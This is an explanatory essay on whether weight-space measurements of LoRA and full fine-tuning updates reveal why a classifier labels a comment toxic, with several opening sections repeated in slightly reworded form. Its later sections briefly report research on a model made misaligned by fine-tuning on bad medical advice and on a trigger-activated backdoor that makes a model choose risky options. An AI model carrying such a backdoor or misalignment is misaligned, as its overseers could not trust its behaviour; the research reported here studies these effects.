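# Whether weight-space signals reveal the reasons behind a fine-tuned model's classifications

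## Fine-tuned classifiers, and three meanings of "the reason"

A text classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment on a news site. Many classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network whose weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) come from an earlier and much larger training run on general text. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. The weight update, written ΔW for a single matrix, is the new weights minus the old ones. Researchers can measure how large an update is, where in the network it lies, and how much it adds to the computation on a given comment. It is harder to tell whether these measurements, called weight-space signals, also explain why the classifier gave that comment its label, and the answer depends a good deal on what "why"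 means.

### From a pretrained network to a verdict

The network cuts a comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer changes the vectors with two kinds of weight matrix. Attention matrices carry information from one token to another, and MLP matrices transform each token's vector by itself. Developers can get a label from the last layer's output in two ways. They can attach a classification head, a small new matrix that multiplies the final vector and returns one score per class. They can also keep the model's existing output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next word, and train the model until the top-scoring token is the verdict.

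Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared a classification head with a verdict token on a task closely related to toxicity detection, sorting chatbot prompts into safe and unsafe. The choice made little difference to accuracy, but it changes what fine-tuning has to do. With a head, the pretrained layers need only make the classes separable. With a verdict token, they must shift probability across roughly 50,000 tokens until the old output layer produces the label. Fine-tuning might therefore change quite different parts of two classifiers with the same accuracy. A head also has no useful earlier state to restore, because its weights were newly initialized before fine-tuning, so there is no unadapted toxicity classifier to compare with.

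The scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a classifier gives the comment "As a gay man I found this film idiotic" a logit of 2.1 for toxic and 0.8 for not toxic. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the margin for toxic is 1.3. The classifier chooses the class with a positive margin. With two classes, the probability of a class with margin m is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the probability of toxic is about 79%.

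It is better to track the margin than the toxic logit. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged, including one that adds the same constant to every logit. If fine-tuning added 5 to both scores of the film comment, the toxic logit would more than triple but the decision would stay the same, so someone tracking only that logit would report a large effect.

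### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may move, and the update is as big an object as the model itself: for GPT-3, 175 billion numbers per task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the pretrained matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and learn the update as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k.

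The number r is the rank, and it caps how many independent directions the update can have. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers in place of 1,048,576. On an input vector x the layer computes

h = W₀x + s·BAx,

where s is a fixed scale. Hu and colleagues set s to α/r, with α a constant that the developer picks. Strictly, then, the update is s·BA, and the short form ΔW = BA leaves the scale understood. B starts at zero, so the update is zero at the first training step and everything in it at the end comes from fine-tuning.

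Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough on GPT-3 for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. On GLUE, a set of language tasks that are mostly classification, their LoRA version of the pretrained model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trainable numbers, compared with a published 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million. Alderete and colleagues found full fine-tuning 2 to 3 percentage points ahead at conventional learning rates, though on one of their two architectures the gap closed once they used the same search to choose the learning rate for both methods. Still, a classifier can reach much the same accuracy whether or not its update is confined to a few directions.

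Some of what a measurement finds in a LoRA update results from the developer's choices about scaling and adapter placement. Alderete and colleagues scaled the update by α/√r, whereas the original formula uses α/r. With their α of 64 and rank of 16, the factor is 16 instead of 4, so the same trained matrices B and A would yield an update four times as large under their convention. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP matrices, while Alderete and colleagues adapted every linear layer in the attention and MLP blocks. The update is exactly zero wherever there is no adapter, so its location partly reflects where the developer placed adapters.

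The adapter's term is separate from W₀x, so it is easy to switch off. Subtracting the update from a merged matrix restores W₀, and skipping the term for one run has the same effect without changing the stored weights. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* defines what an adapter adds to a component as the component's output with the adapter minus its output without it. Anyone who kept the original weights can make the same comparison after full fine-tuning.

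## Fine-tuned classifiers, and three meanings of "the reason"

A text classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment on a news site. Many classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a neural network whose weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) come from an earlier and much larger training run on general text. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task. The weight update is the difference between the new weights and the old ones, written ΔW for a single matrix. Researchers can measure how large an update is, where in the network it lies, and how much it adds to the computation on a given comment. These measurements are called weight-space signals. It is harder to tell whether they also explain why the classifier gave a comment its label, and the answer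 depends largely on what "why" means.

### From a pretrained network to a verdict

The network cuts a comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer changes these vectors with two kinds of weight matrices. Attention matrices carry information between tokens, and MLP matrices transform each token's vector separately. To turn the last layer's output into a label, developers can add a classification head, a small new matrix that multiplies the final vector and returns one score per class. Or they can keep the model's existing output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next word, and train the model until the top-scoring token is the label.

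Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared classification heads with verdict tokens on sorting chatbot prompts into safe and unsafe, a task similar to toxicity detection. The choice made little difference to accuracy, but it changes what fine-tuning has to do. With a head, the pretrained layers need only make the classes separable, whereas a verdict token requires them to shift probability across roughly 50,000 tokens until the old output layer produces the label. Fine-tuning might therefore change quite different parts of two classifiers with the same accuracy. A head also starts from fresh weights, so there is no earlier state worth restoring and no unadapted toxicity classifier to compare with.

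The scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a classifier gives the comment "As a gay man I found this film idiotic" a logit of 2.1 for toxic and 0.8 for not toxic. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so the margin for toxic is 1.3. The classifier predicts the class whose margin is positive. With two classes, the probability of a class depends only on its margin m and equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the probability of toxic is about 79%.

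The margin is better to track than the toxic logit. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged, including a shift that adds the same constant to every logit. If fine-tuning added 5 to both logits for the film comment, the toxic logit would more than triple, and someone tracking only that logit would report a large effect even though the decision had not changed.

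### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning every weight may move, and the update is as big an object as the model itself: for GPT-3, 175 billion numbers per task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the pretrained matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and learn the update as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k.

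The number r is the rank, and it caps how many independent directions the update can have. For a square matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers in place of 1,048,576. On an input vector x the layer computes

h = W₀x + s·BAx,

where s is a fixed scale. Hu and colleagues set s to α/r, with α a constant that the developer picks. Strictly, then, the update is s·BA, and the short form ΔW = BA leaves the scale understood. B starts at zero, so the update is zero at the first training step and everything in it at the end comes from fine-tuning.

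Hu and colleagues found that a LoRA update of rank one or two was enough for GPT-3 matrices whose full rank is 12,288. On GLUE, a set of language tasks most of which are classification, their LoRA version of the pretrained model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trainable parameters, compared with a published 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million. Alderete and colleagues found full fine-tuning 2 to 3 percentage points ahead at conventional learning rates, but on one of their two architectures the gap closed when they used the same search to choose the learning rate for both methods. So a classifier can reach much the same accuracy whether or not its update is confined to a few directions.

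Some of what a measurement finds in a LoRA update results from the developer's choices. Alderete and colleagues scaled the update by α/√r instead of the original α/r. With their α of 64 and rank of 16, the scaling factor is 16 instead of 4, so the same matrices B and A produce an update four times as large. The developer also chooses where to put adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP matrices, while Alderete and colleagues adapted every linear layer in both. The update is exactly zero wherever there is no adapter, so its location in the model partly reflects where the developer placed adapters.

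The adapter's term is separate from W₀x, so it is easy to switch off. Subtracting the update from a merged matrix recovers W₀, and skipping the term for one run has the same effect without changing the stored weights. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) defines what the adapter adds to a component as the component's output with the adapter minus its output without it. The same method works after full fine-tuning if the original weights are available.

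### One comment, three questions

Suppose the site removes the comment about the film, and people start asking why.

The site's data team may want to know the training reason, meaning what in the training made the classifier behave this way. For example, the training set may have held many abusive comments containing the word "gay" and very few friendly ones. An engineer may ask for the component reason, meaning which internal parts produced the decision. The engineer might learn that the update to one attention matrix in layer 9 raises the toxic score, and that the comment would have passed without it. The man who wrote the comment wants to know the input reason, meaning whether "idiotic" or "gay" caused the removal. Only the input reason is much use for his appeal, since the site may well have a policy against insults but presumably has none against a film reviewer saying he is gay.

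The three answers can all be true at once, and none of them follows from another. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods into the same three groups, which they call data attribution, component attribution and feature attribution. They argue that the three have more in common than their separate research communities suppose, because all of them perturb something, take gradients, or fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour. Although the techniques overlap, each group scores a different kind of object (a training example, a part of the network, or a piece of the input), so the engineer cannot tell from a high score for layer 9 which word that layer was responding to.

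### Association, intervention, counterfactual

All three reasons are causal claims, and causal claims need particular kinds of evidence. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, arranges these kinds in a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest is association, such as the fact that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, such as what will happen if the shop doubles the price. Old sales figures can't settle that, because earlier price rises came under other market conditions. The highest is counterfactuals, which concern a case that has already happened, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. An answer at a higher level also settles the questions below it, but *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) presents a theorem that data from one level virtually always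 leave the higher levels open.

The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is a barometer. Its reading predicts storms because both depend on air pressure, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. This is a valid test of causation only if the hand alone sets the needle's position, doesn't follow the air pressure, and doesn't affect the weather by any other route. A drug trial without a placebo group breaks the last condition, because being given a pill may help patients recover, whatever the pill contains.

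The philosopher James Woodward (1997) ties explanation closely to such changes. He argues that an explanation must show not only that an outcome was to be expected, but also how it would have changed if the conditions had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses this interventionist account alongside rival ones, on which explaining something means describing its mechanism. Woodward's account has a practical advantage for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can make the changes and observe the results.

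At the association level, layer 9's update adds more to the computation across a thousand comments when the verdict is toxic. At the intervention level, switching the update off changes some of the toxic verdicts to non-toxic. At the counterfactual level, the margin on the film comment would have been −0.4 without the update instead of 1.3.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions for chatbots that refuse harmful requests. If an internal activation predicts refusal, then refusal can be decoded at that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, then the activation affects refusal under the conditions tested, but it may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not persist under new jailbreaks.

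They also hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strong for the narrow case of switching off an update. Unlike Pearl's patient, who cannot both take the drug and not take it, a classifier can process the same comment with and without the update, all else equal, so the difference in margin can be measured for that comment. The two runs don't show what the update represents, because switching it off removes everything it does, whether that is a response to "gay", to rudeness in general, or to something nobody has a word for. The difference can also depend on the other updates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the effect of one cause in a non-linear system depends on the values of the others, so layer 9's update could contribute 1.7 points of margin with the other updates in place and next to nothing without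 them.

### What each reason requires

Establishing a training reason requires changing the training data and training again. The simplest method is to leave out one example, retrain, and compare, but repeating this for every example takes far too much computation, so most methods approximate it. An observation about the data cannot establish a training reason by itself. Alderete and colleagues found that their trained safety classifiers flagged 27% to 66% of benign but harmful-looking prompts as unsafe. Their training set also contained 3,363 unsafe prompts twice, which raised the unsafe share to 59.1%, against 52.8% in the test set. They say the repeats may have contributed to the false flags, but confirming this would require a second set of models trained without them.

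Establishing a component reason requires changing the component, such as by restoring a matrix to its old weights or replacing an activation with one from another run (activation patching). These tests may not identify a single place where the decision happens. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 18 models with LoRA adapters that classified text by producing one label token. With the adapter active only at the last input position, where its output adds directly to the label's logit, the models kept 92% to 101% of the gain from fine-tuning. With the adapter active everywhere except that position, they kept 68% to 100%. In many of the models, each arrangement was nearly sufficient, so neither was strictly necessary. Testing only the first arrangement could have misleadingly suggested that the decision happens at the last position.

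Testing for an input reason means changing the comment. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an explanation of an image's classification as a smallest set of pixels that still produces the original class when other data replace the rest of the image. The explanations it reports averaged 3% to 5% of the image. For the film comment, the equivalent is the fewest words that keep it classified as toxic when the others are masked. "Idiotic" and "gay" might each be enough alone, in which case deleting either one leaves the classification unchanged and a careless tester concludes that neither mattered. Deleting a word can also leave a broken sentence, whose oddness may itself change the score, so replacing "gay" with "tall" is a cleaner test.

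### From a large update to a reason

An explanation that starts from the size of an update needs three premises:

1. This update is large.
2. Large updates matter most to the output.
3. What matters most to the output is the reason.

If all three premises hold, the update is the reason. *Explaining Fine Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals A Knowledge Graph Driven Framework* (2025) makes a similar argument about a model that generates bioinformatics toolchains rather than classifications. It measures how far the LoRA adapter shifts each token's internal representation, and takes large shifts at certain nodes of the input graph as a sign that those nodes "play a more critical role" in the fine-tuning. It also masks the nodes and compares the outputs, so the shifts are not its only evidence. But inferring a critical role from a large shift relies on premise 2, with the size of a token's shift in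 place of the size of an update.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and there is little to dispute in it except how to measure size. It doesn't establish even an association, because it doesn't relate the update to any output. Premise 2 is the claim that intervening on a large update should change the output more than intervening on a small one. Measuring sizes cannot establish this, and exceptions are easy to construct. One is an update that adds 5 to both logits, which leaves their difference unchanged. Another is a large update that acts only on directions in which real comments have almost no component, so that ΔWx stays near zero. Whether trained classifiers contain many such updates is an empirical question.

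Premise 3 confuses different meanings of "reason". An update is part of the network, so the argument can establish at most a component reason, and the man who wrote the comment asked for a different kind. ΔW is also the same matrix for every comment the site receives, including thousands that the classifier let pass, so the size of the update cannot distinguish the film comment, which was removed, from the ones that stayed up.

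## Measuring the size of an update and what it adds to one input

The size of a matrix can be measured in more than one way, and updates can rank differently depending on the measure. Some measures need only the weights before and after fine-tuning. Others also need an input, because they describe what the update adds when the classifier processes a particular comment.

### Norms and singular values

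The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

‖ΔW‖_F = √(Σᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ²)

The Frobenius norm of an update, ‖ΔW‖_F, grows with the number of entries in the matrix. If fine-tuning changes every entry by 0.001, the norm is 1 for a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and 2 for one with 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns. MLP matrices are often several times as big as attention matrices, so they can rank highest by Frobenius norm only because they have more entries. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the mean squared entry, ‖ΔW‖_F² divided by the number of entries.

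Another option is to divide the update's norm by the norm of the original weights, giving ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F. An update of norm 2 is a 2% change to a matrix of norm 100 and a 20% change to a matrix of norm 10. This relative norm is also unaffected by some arbitrary choices of scale. In an attention layer, the value matrix produces the vectors that tokens pass to one another, and the output matrix transforms the result. Multiplying the value matrix by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 does not change what the network computes. Rescaling both the original and the fine-tuned weights this way would multiply the norm of the value matrix's update by 10 but leave its relative norm the same.

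Singular value decomposition gives more detail. It splits an update of rank r into r ordered parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each vₖ is a unit vector in the layer's input space, and each uₖ is a unit vector in its output space. The vₖ are perpendicular to each other, and so are the uₖ. The singular value σₖ is how many units of uₖ the update adds to the output for each unit of vₖ in the input.

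The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, which is the most that the update can add per unit of input length. The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), counts all the singular values. The stable rank, ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁², measures how evenly the strength is spread across them. An update with a single nonzero singular value of 5 has Frobenius and spectral norms of 5 and a stable rank of 1. An update with four singular values of 2.5 has the same Frobenius norm, but its spectral norm is 2.5 and its stable rank is 4.

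All these numbers depend partly on how the developer trained the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the mean squared change in one LoRA training step is proportional to the rank, the square of the scaling factor and the square of the learning rate, other things being equal. They also show that different combinations of scaling factor, learning rate and starting values can produce the same sequence of updates. By their analysis, LoRA updates grow much more slowly than those of full fine-tuning, so a small LoRA norm next to a large full fine-tuning norm may reflect only the training method. They call magnitude the fundamental driver of LoRA's performance, but that claim is about how well training converges and doesn't establish which update decides a verdict within a trained classifier.

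### Why the factors A and B cannot be read separately

A LoRA file stores B and A, and it is tempting to measure those directly. The trouble is that many pairs give the same product. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

If G multiplies everything by 10, B becomes ten times as large and A a tenth as large, but the classifier's outputs don't change. G can also mix the columns of B, so a single column need not correspond to any particular thing the adapter does.

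Multiplying the two factor norms doesn't solve the problem. The product ‖B‖_F‖A‖_F is an upper bound on ‖BA‖_F, and *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses it to motivate a penalty on the growth of LoRA updates, as a proxy for stability rather than a guarantee. A small bound implies a small update, but the update can also be small when the bound is large. For example, if B's two columns in a rank-2 adapter are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are A's two rows, the bound is 2 and the true norm is about 1.4. If G then multiplies B's first column by 10 and its second by 0.1, and divides A's corresponding rows by the same factors, the bound rises to about 100 while the update stays the same.

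Factor norms can also depend more on the factors' starting values than on the training that follows. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a small network trained on synthetic data with both factors starting from non-zero values, the norms of A and B barely changed while the loss fell considerably.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity by converting every adapter to its singular value decomposition, which depends only on the product BA. They do it without building the full matrix:

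1. Split B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A. This is the QR decomposition: the columns of each Q are perpendicular vectors of length one, and each R is a small r × r matrix.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Decompose M into singular values and directions, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
4. Convert the directions back to full size with U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

Substituting these into BA gives ΔW = UΣVᵀ, so the small matrix M has the same singular values as the whole update. In their timing test, the shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full matrix. The scale s multiplies every singular value, so comparisons between adapters with different scales must include it.

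The singular directions are ambiguous in two ways. Reversing the signs of uₖ and vₖ together leaves the update unchanged, so Han and colleagues use a fixed sign convention. When several singular values are equal, as with the four values of 2.5 above, their input directions can also be rotated among themselves if the output directions rotate to match. Nearly equal values are a problem in practice, because a tiny change in the weights can rotate the individual directions a long way. An engineer who finds that "direction 3" responds to insults should therefore check that σ₃ is well separated from σ₂ and σ₄.

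Han and colleagues tested the method by applying random matrices G to trained adapters, which changed their weights but not their behavior. They then fed the rewritten adapters to a network that predicts an adapter's properties from its weights. The network's predictions hardly changed with the canonical form but became inconsistent without it.

### What the update adds to one comment

The canonical form is still the same for every comment, so its norm and singular values can't explain why two comments got different labels. The simplest measure that does vary with the comment is the update's contribution, ΔWx:

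ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·x)uᵣ

The dot product vₖ·x is the amount of the input direction vₖ in x. Suppose an update has only one nonzero singular value, 5, and v₁·x is 0.2 for the film comment and 6 for another comment. The update then adds a vector of length 1 for the film comment and length 30 for the other.

If the coordinates of x were independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one, the average of ‖ΔWx‖² would equal the squared Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F². But the vectors that comments produce vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the norm can badly misstate how much the update adds for a typical comment.

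With rank 1, the contribution is always a multiple of the same vector u₁. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) use this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* to study a model that became more generally misaligned after they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Their rank-1 adapter multiplies a fixed vector by one number for each input, so they can study when that number is large.

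The contribution of one matrix says nothing about what the rest of the network does with it. To include that, researchers run the model twice, with the adapter on and off, and subtract the hidden states (the vectors that the layers pass along). Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, takes the length of this difference at the last layer, for each token t:

αₜ = ‖hₜ(adapter on) − hₜ(adapter off)‖

ARCA trains models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, where one reward at the end has to be divided among hundreds of tokens. It gives more of the credit to tokens with a larger difference. On 200 held-out problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 59% right, compared with 62% when every token got equal credit. With four attempts per problem, ARCA scored 68% and equal credit 67.5%. Each method had only one training run, so gaps of this size could easily be noise,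 and the results give little reason to think that a large difference marks an important token.

The hidden-state difference also includes more than the sum of the adapters' contributions. Once an early adapter changes a vector, the later frozen weights receive a different input and produce a different output, even in layers without an adapter. Lafuente-Mercado writes the difference as the sum of the BAx terms plus a cross-layer term, which he treats as a higher-order correction. That seems optimistic, because if an early adapter changes a later layer's input by δ, the frozen matrix there adds W₀δ, which is proportional to δ and may be larger than it.

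*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) goes further and equates the whole difference with BAx. Its measurements are still useful. They come from Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 42 layers, after LoRA fine-tuning of its attention matrices on 10,000 instruction-following examples. At rank 4, the average difference had a length of 18 at layer 5 and 321 at layer 38. The figure at layer 38 includes what earlier layers added, as transformed by the frozen weights, so the late updates were not necessarily eighteen times as large. Hidden states in such models also tend to grow with depth, so the relative change may have grown much less. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 reduced the training loss from 1.13 to 0.99 but increased the length of the difference at layer 38 only from 321 to 331, so the length barely reflects what the better-fitting adapter had additionally learned.

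For a classifier, the obvious improvement is to ask how much of the difference points toward a class. Let c be the head's weights for "toxic" minus its weights for "not toxic". If the head reads the hidden state directly, the adapter changes the toxic margin by

c · (h(adapter on) − h(adapter off)),

with the trained head in both runs. This is the projection of the difference onto the class direction, multiplied by the length of c. It has a sign, and it is zero for any change perpendicular to c, however long. *Frames2LoRA* (2026), which generates LoRA adapters from video for a vision-language model, applies a similar measure at each of 24 layers. Its adapters' shifts line up best with the answer direction in the later layers, and it calls the Frobenius norm an incomplete measure of an adapter's importance.

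Before the last layer, this kind of projection measures only direct effects on the answer and misses effects that pass through later layers. For example, a vector perpendicular to c at layer 9 may still help layer 12 recognise an insult. According to the forum version of *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the rank-1 adapter's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the main misalignment direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet the effects of the two converged in later layers.

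### Adapters that add nearly the same direction to every text

An adapter's contribution can vary from one comment to the next, but for some adapters it varies surprisingly little. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examined models that draw conclusions that never appear in their training data. In one task, a model learns the distances from "City 12345" to various real cities and can then identify City 12345. The adapters had rank 64 and were applied to one MLP matrix in one layer of Gemma 3 12B.

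For each task, the researchers recorded what the adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet. Across the 780 pairs of these 40 vectors, the absolute cosine similarity was almost always close to 1. The adapter's rank of 64 lets it use 64 independent directions, but on these texts it mostly used one. The researchers conclude that such an adapter is essentially a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way.

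If a toxicity adapter added the same vector to every comment just before the head, it would shift every margin by the same amount, like a change of threshold. The shift might cause the film comment to be removed, but the difference between its margin and any other comment's would come entirely from the original weights and the head.

Cosine similarity ignores length, though, so an adapter could add a long vector to one comment and almost nothing to the next and still score 1. Taking the absolute value also hides the sign, so the adapter could push one comment toward "toxic" and another away from it. The researchers write that the adapter "(conditionally)" adds a vector along a single direction. They left out early tokens, where the vectors sometimes spike in size, and used only two passages for each task's comparison. In the one task they report in detail, extracting the shared direction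 and adding it unconditionally in place of the adapter reproduced the adapter's behaviour in early layers, but less reliably and with worse generalisation. In the city task and a similar one about unnamed functions, the steering vectors they trained from scratch acted only on the codename's tokens.

The histogram of similarities also omits the fourth task, a backdoor, in which the model should choose risky options if a trigger appears in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. A single trained vector, always added at the last token, scored nearly 100% on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Both the vector and LoRA failed the harder test of whether the model could report having a backdoor. The researchers tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that this token picks up the trigger when there is one. A contribution that is identical for every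 input can therefore lead to different decisions when it is added in the middle of a network, because later layers combine it with the rest of the text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that the constant part can contain information about the general subject of the fine-tuning. For 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes, they averaged the hidden-state difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. An AI agent that saw words and sample outputs derived from these averages identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that did not see them.

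Minder and colleagues also tested whether the average direction affects the model. At every token, they replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them. The average difference is thus some evidence about a training reason, since it shows what the training data had in common. It provides no evidence about an input reason, because averaging removes whatever is specific to one text. It may also be less informative for an ordinary toxicity classifier, whose training comments cover many subjects. They found few or no traces after broad chat training, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow data removed most of the traces.

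### A large update that leaves the decision alone

A made-up classifier with three-dimensional vectors shows that a larger update can have a smaller effect on the margin. Its classes are A and B, and the margin for A is the first coordinate of the final vector. Without fine-tuning, the final vector for one input is (−0.5, 1, 0), so the margin is −0.5 and the classifier predicts B. Update 1 adds (0, 6, 0) to this vector, and update 2 adds (0.8, 0, 0). The last two columns of the table show the margin before and after dividing the final vector by its length.

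| Updates switched on | Final vector | Decision | Margin for A | Margin after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (−0.5, 1, 0) | B | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Update 1 only | (−0.5, 7, 0) | B | −0.5 | −0.07 |
| Update 2 only | (0.3, 1, 0) | A | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| Both | (0.3, 7, 0) | A | 0.3 | 0.04 |

Update 1's contribution has length 6 and update 2's has length 0.8, so update 1 accounts for 88% of the summed length. But update 2 flips the decision, while update 1 has no effect on the undivided margin because its contribution lies entirely along the second coordinate. A measure like ARCA's would give the combined difference a length of 6.05, nearly all of it from update 1. The projection of that difference onto the class direction is 0.8 and comes entirely from update 2.

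Projections can also mislead when contributions cancel. Suppose two more updates add 3 and −3 to the first coordinate. Each has a far larger projection than update 2, but together they leave the margin at 0.3. Switching off only the positive one lowers the margin to −2.7 and changes the decision to B, so testing one update at a time would make it seem essential, even though switching off both changes nothing. The hidden-state difference for the whole adapter shows only the net result, so it doesn't reveal these two updates.

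The last column divides by the vector's length, as a simple version of the normalisation that transformers usually apply to the final vector before the head. With both original updates on, the normalised margin is 0.04. Removing update 1 raises it to 0.29, since the vector gets shorter and the first coordinate makes up more of it. So with normalisation, update 1 makes the classifier less confident, but it doesn't change the decision, because dividing by a positive number can't change the margin's sign. It also reduces the effect of update 2, which raises the margin by 0.11 when update 1 is on and by 0.73 when it is off.

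Removing update 1 could change the decision if the head added a constant, or bias, to each score, as many heads do. If the biases lowered the margin for A by 0.1 after normalisation, the margin would be −0.06 with both updates on, and the classifier would choose B. Without update 1, the margin would be 0.19, and the classifier would choose A. Update 1 would then decide the class even though it adds nothing to the coordinate that the margin depends on.

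## What weights predict about a model as a whole

A fine-tuning update may contain a lot of information about a model even when the update's size is a poor guide to a single decision. Several research groups have built predictors that take a model's weights as input and predict facts about the model, such as which kinds of images were in its training set. Someone who downloads an undocumented classifier could use such a predictor to learn about its training without the training data. This is the best case for weight-space signals, and some of the results are impressive.

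### Recovering the training data and the accuracy

Han and colleagues' method, W2T, starts from the canonical form of an adapter, which consists of its singular values and directions. It turns each singular value and its two directions into a token. A small transformer then predicts labels for the adapter as a whole from the tokens of all the adapted matrices.

In one test, W2T trained 10,177 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity. Its method then had to predict 40 attributes of the person, such as grey hair, from the weights alone. The predictions are scored by AUC (area under the ROC curve). For grey hair, this is the probability that a randomly chosen adapter for a grey-haired celebrity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen adapter for a celebrity without grey hair. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and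 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. Guessing gives about 0.5.

W2T's AUC on the celebrities was 0.90. Three standard networks that took the raw factors B and A as input scored between 0.49 and 0.61, so they could not use most of the information while the factors remained ambiguous. W2T did much worse on text. Han and colleagues trained 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each on a single short text, and W2T predicted which of 28 emotions the text expressed with an AUC of only 0.61. A toxicity classifier trains on many thousands of comments, which presumably leave a stronger trace in its weights than one text can, but the celebrity result still may not carry over.

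W2T also predicted how accurately 10,000 adapters would answer ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its average error was 0.32 percentage points, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.95, where 1 means the same order. All these adapters were trained on the same data and differed in settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so W2T may have picked up mainly how much each adapter had trained. In a third test, Han and colleagues took 1,296 adapters for four other tasks and used the same network, without further training, to find the ones for a given task. It scored 66 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 36 for cosine similarity between the raw weights, but cosine similarity did better on one of the four tasks, school mathematics.

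Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, tested whether the update is more informative than the fine-tuned weights. They took image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and multiplied one layer's matrix by learned vectors called probes. An encoder then predicted from the results which classes of images the classifier had trained on. For classifiers based on ResNet, a widely used image network, accuracy was 91.1% with the fine-tuned weights and 96.8% with the update, obtained by subtracting the pretrained weights. Subtracting a random matrix with the same norm as the pretrained one gave 91.2%, so the gain came from isolating the update. There was no gain for DINO, another pretrained image model, where accuracy was 77.9% either way.

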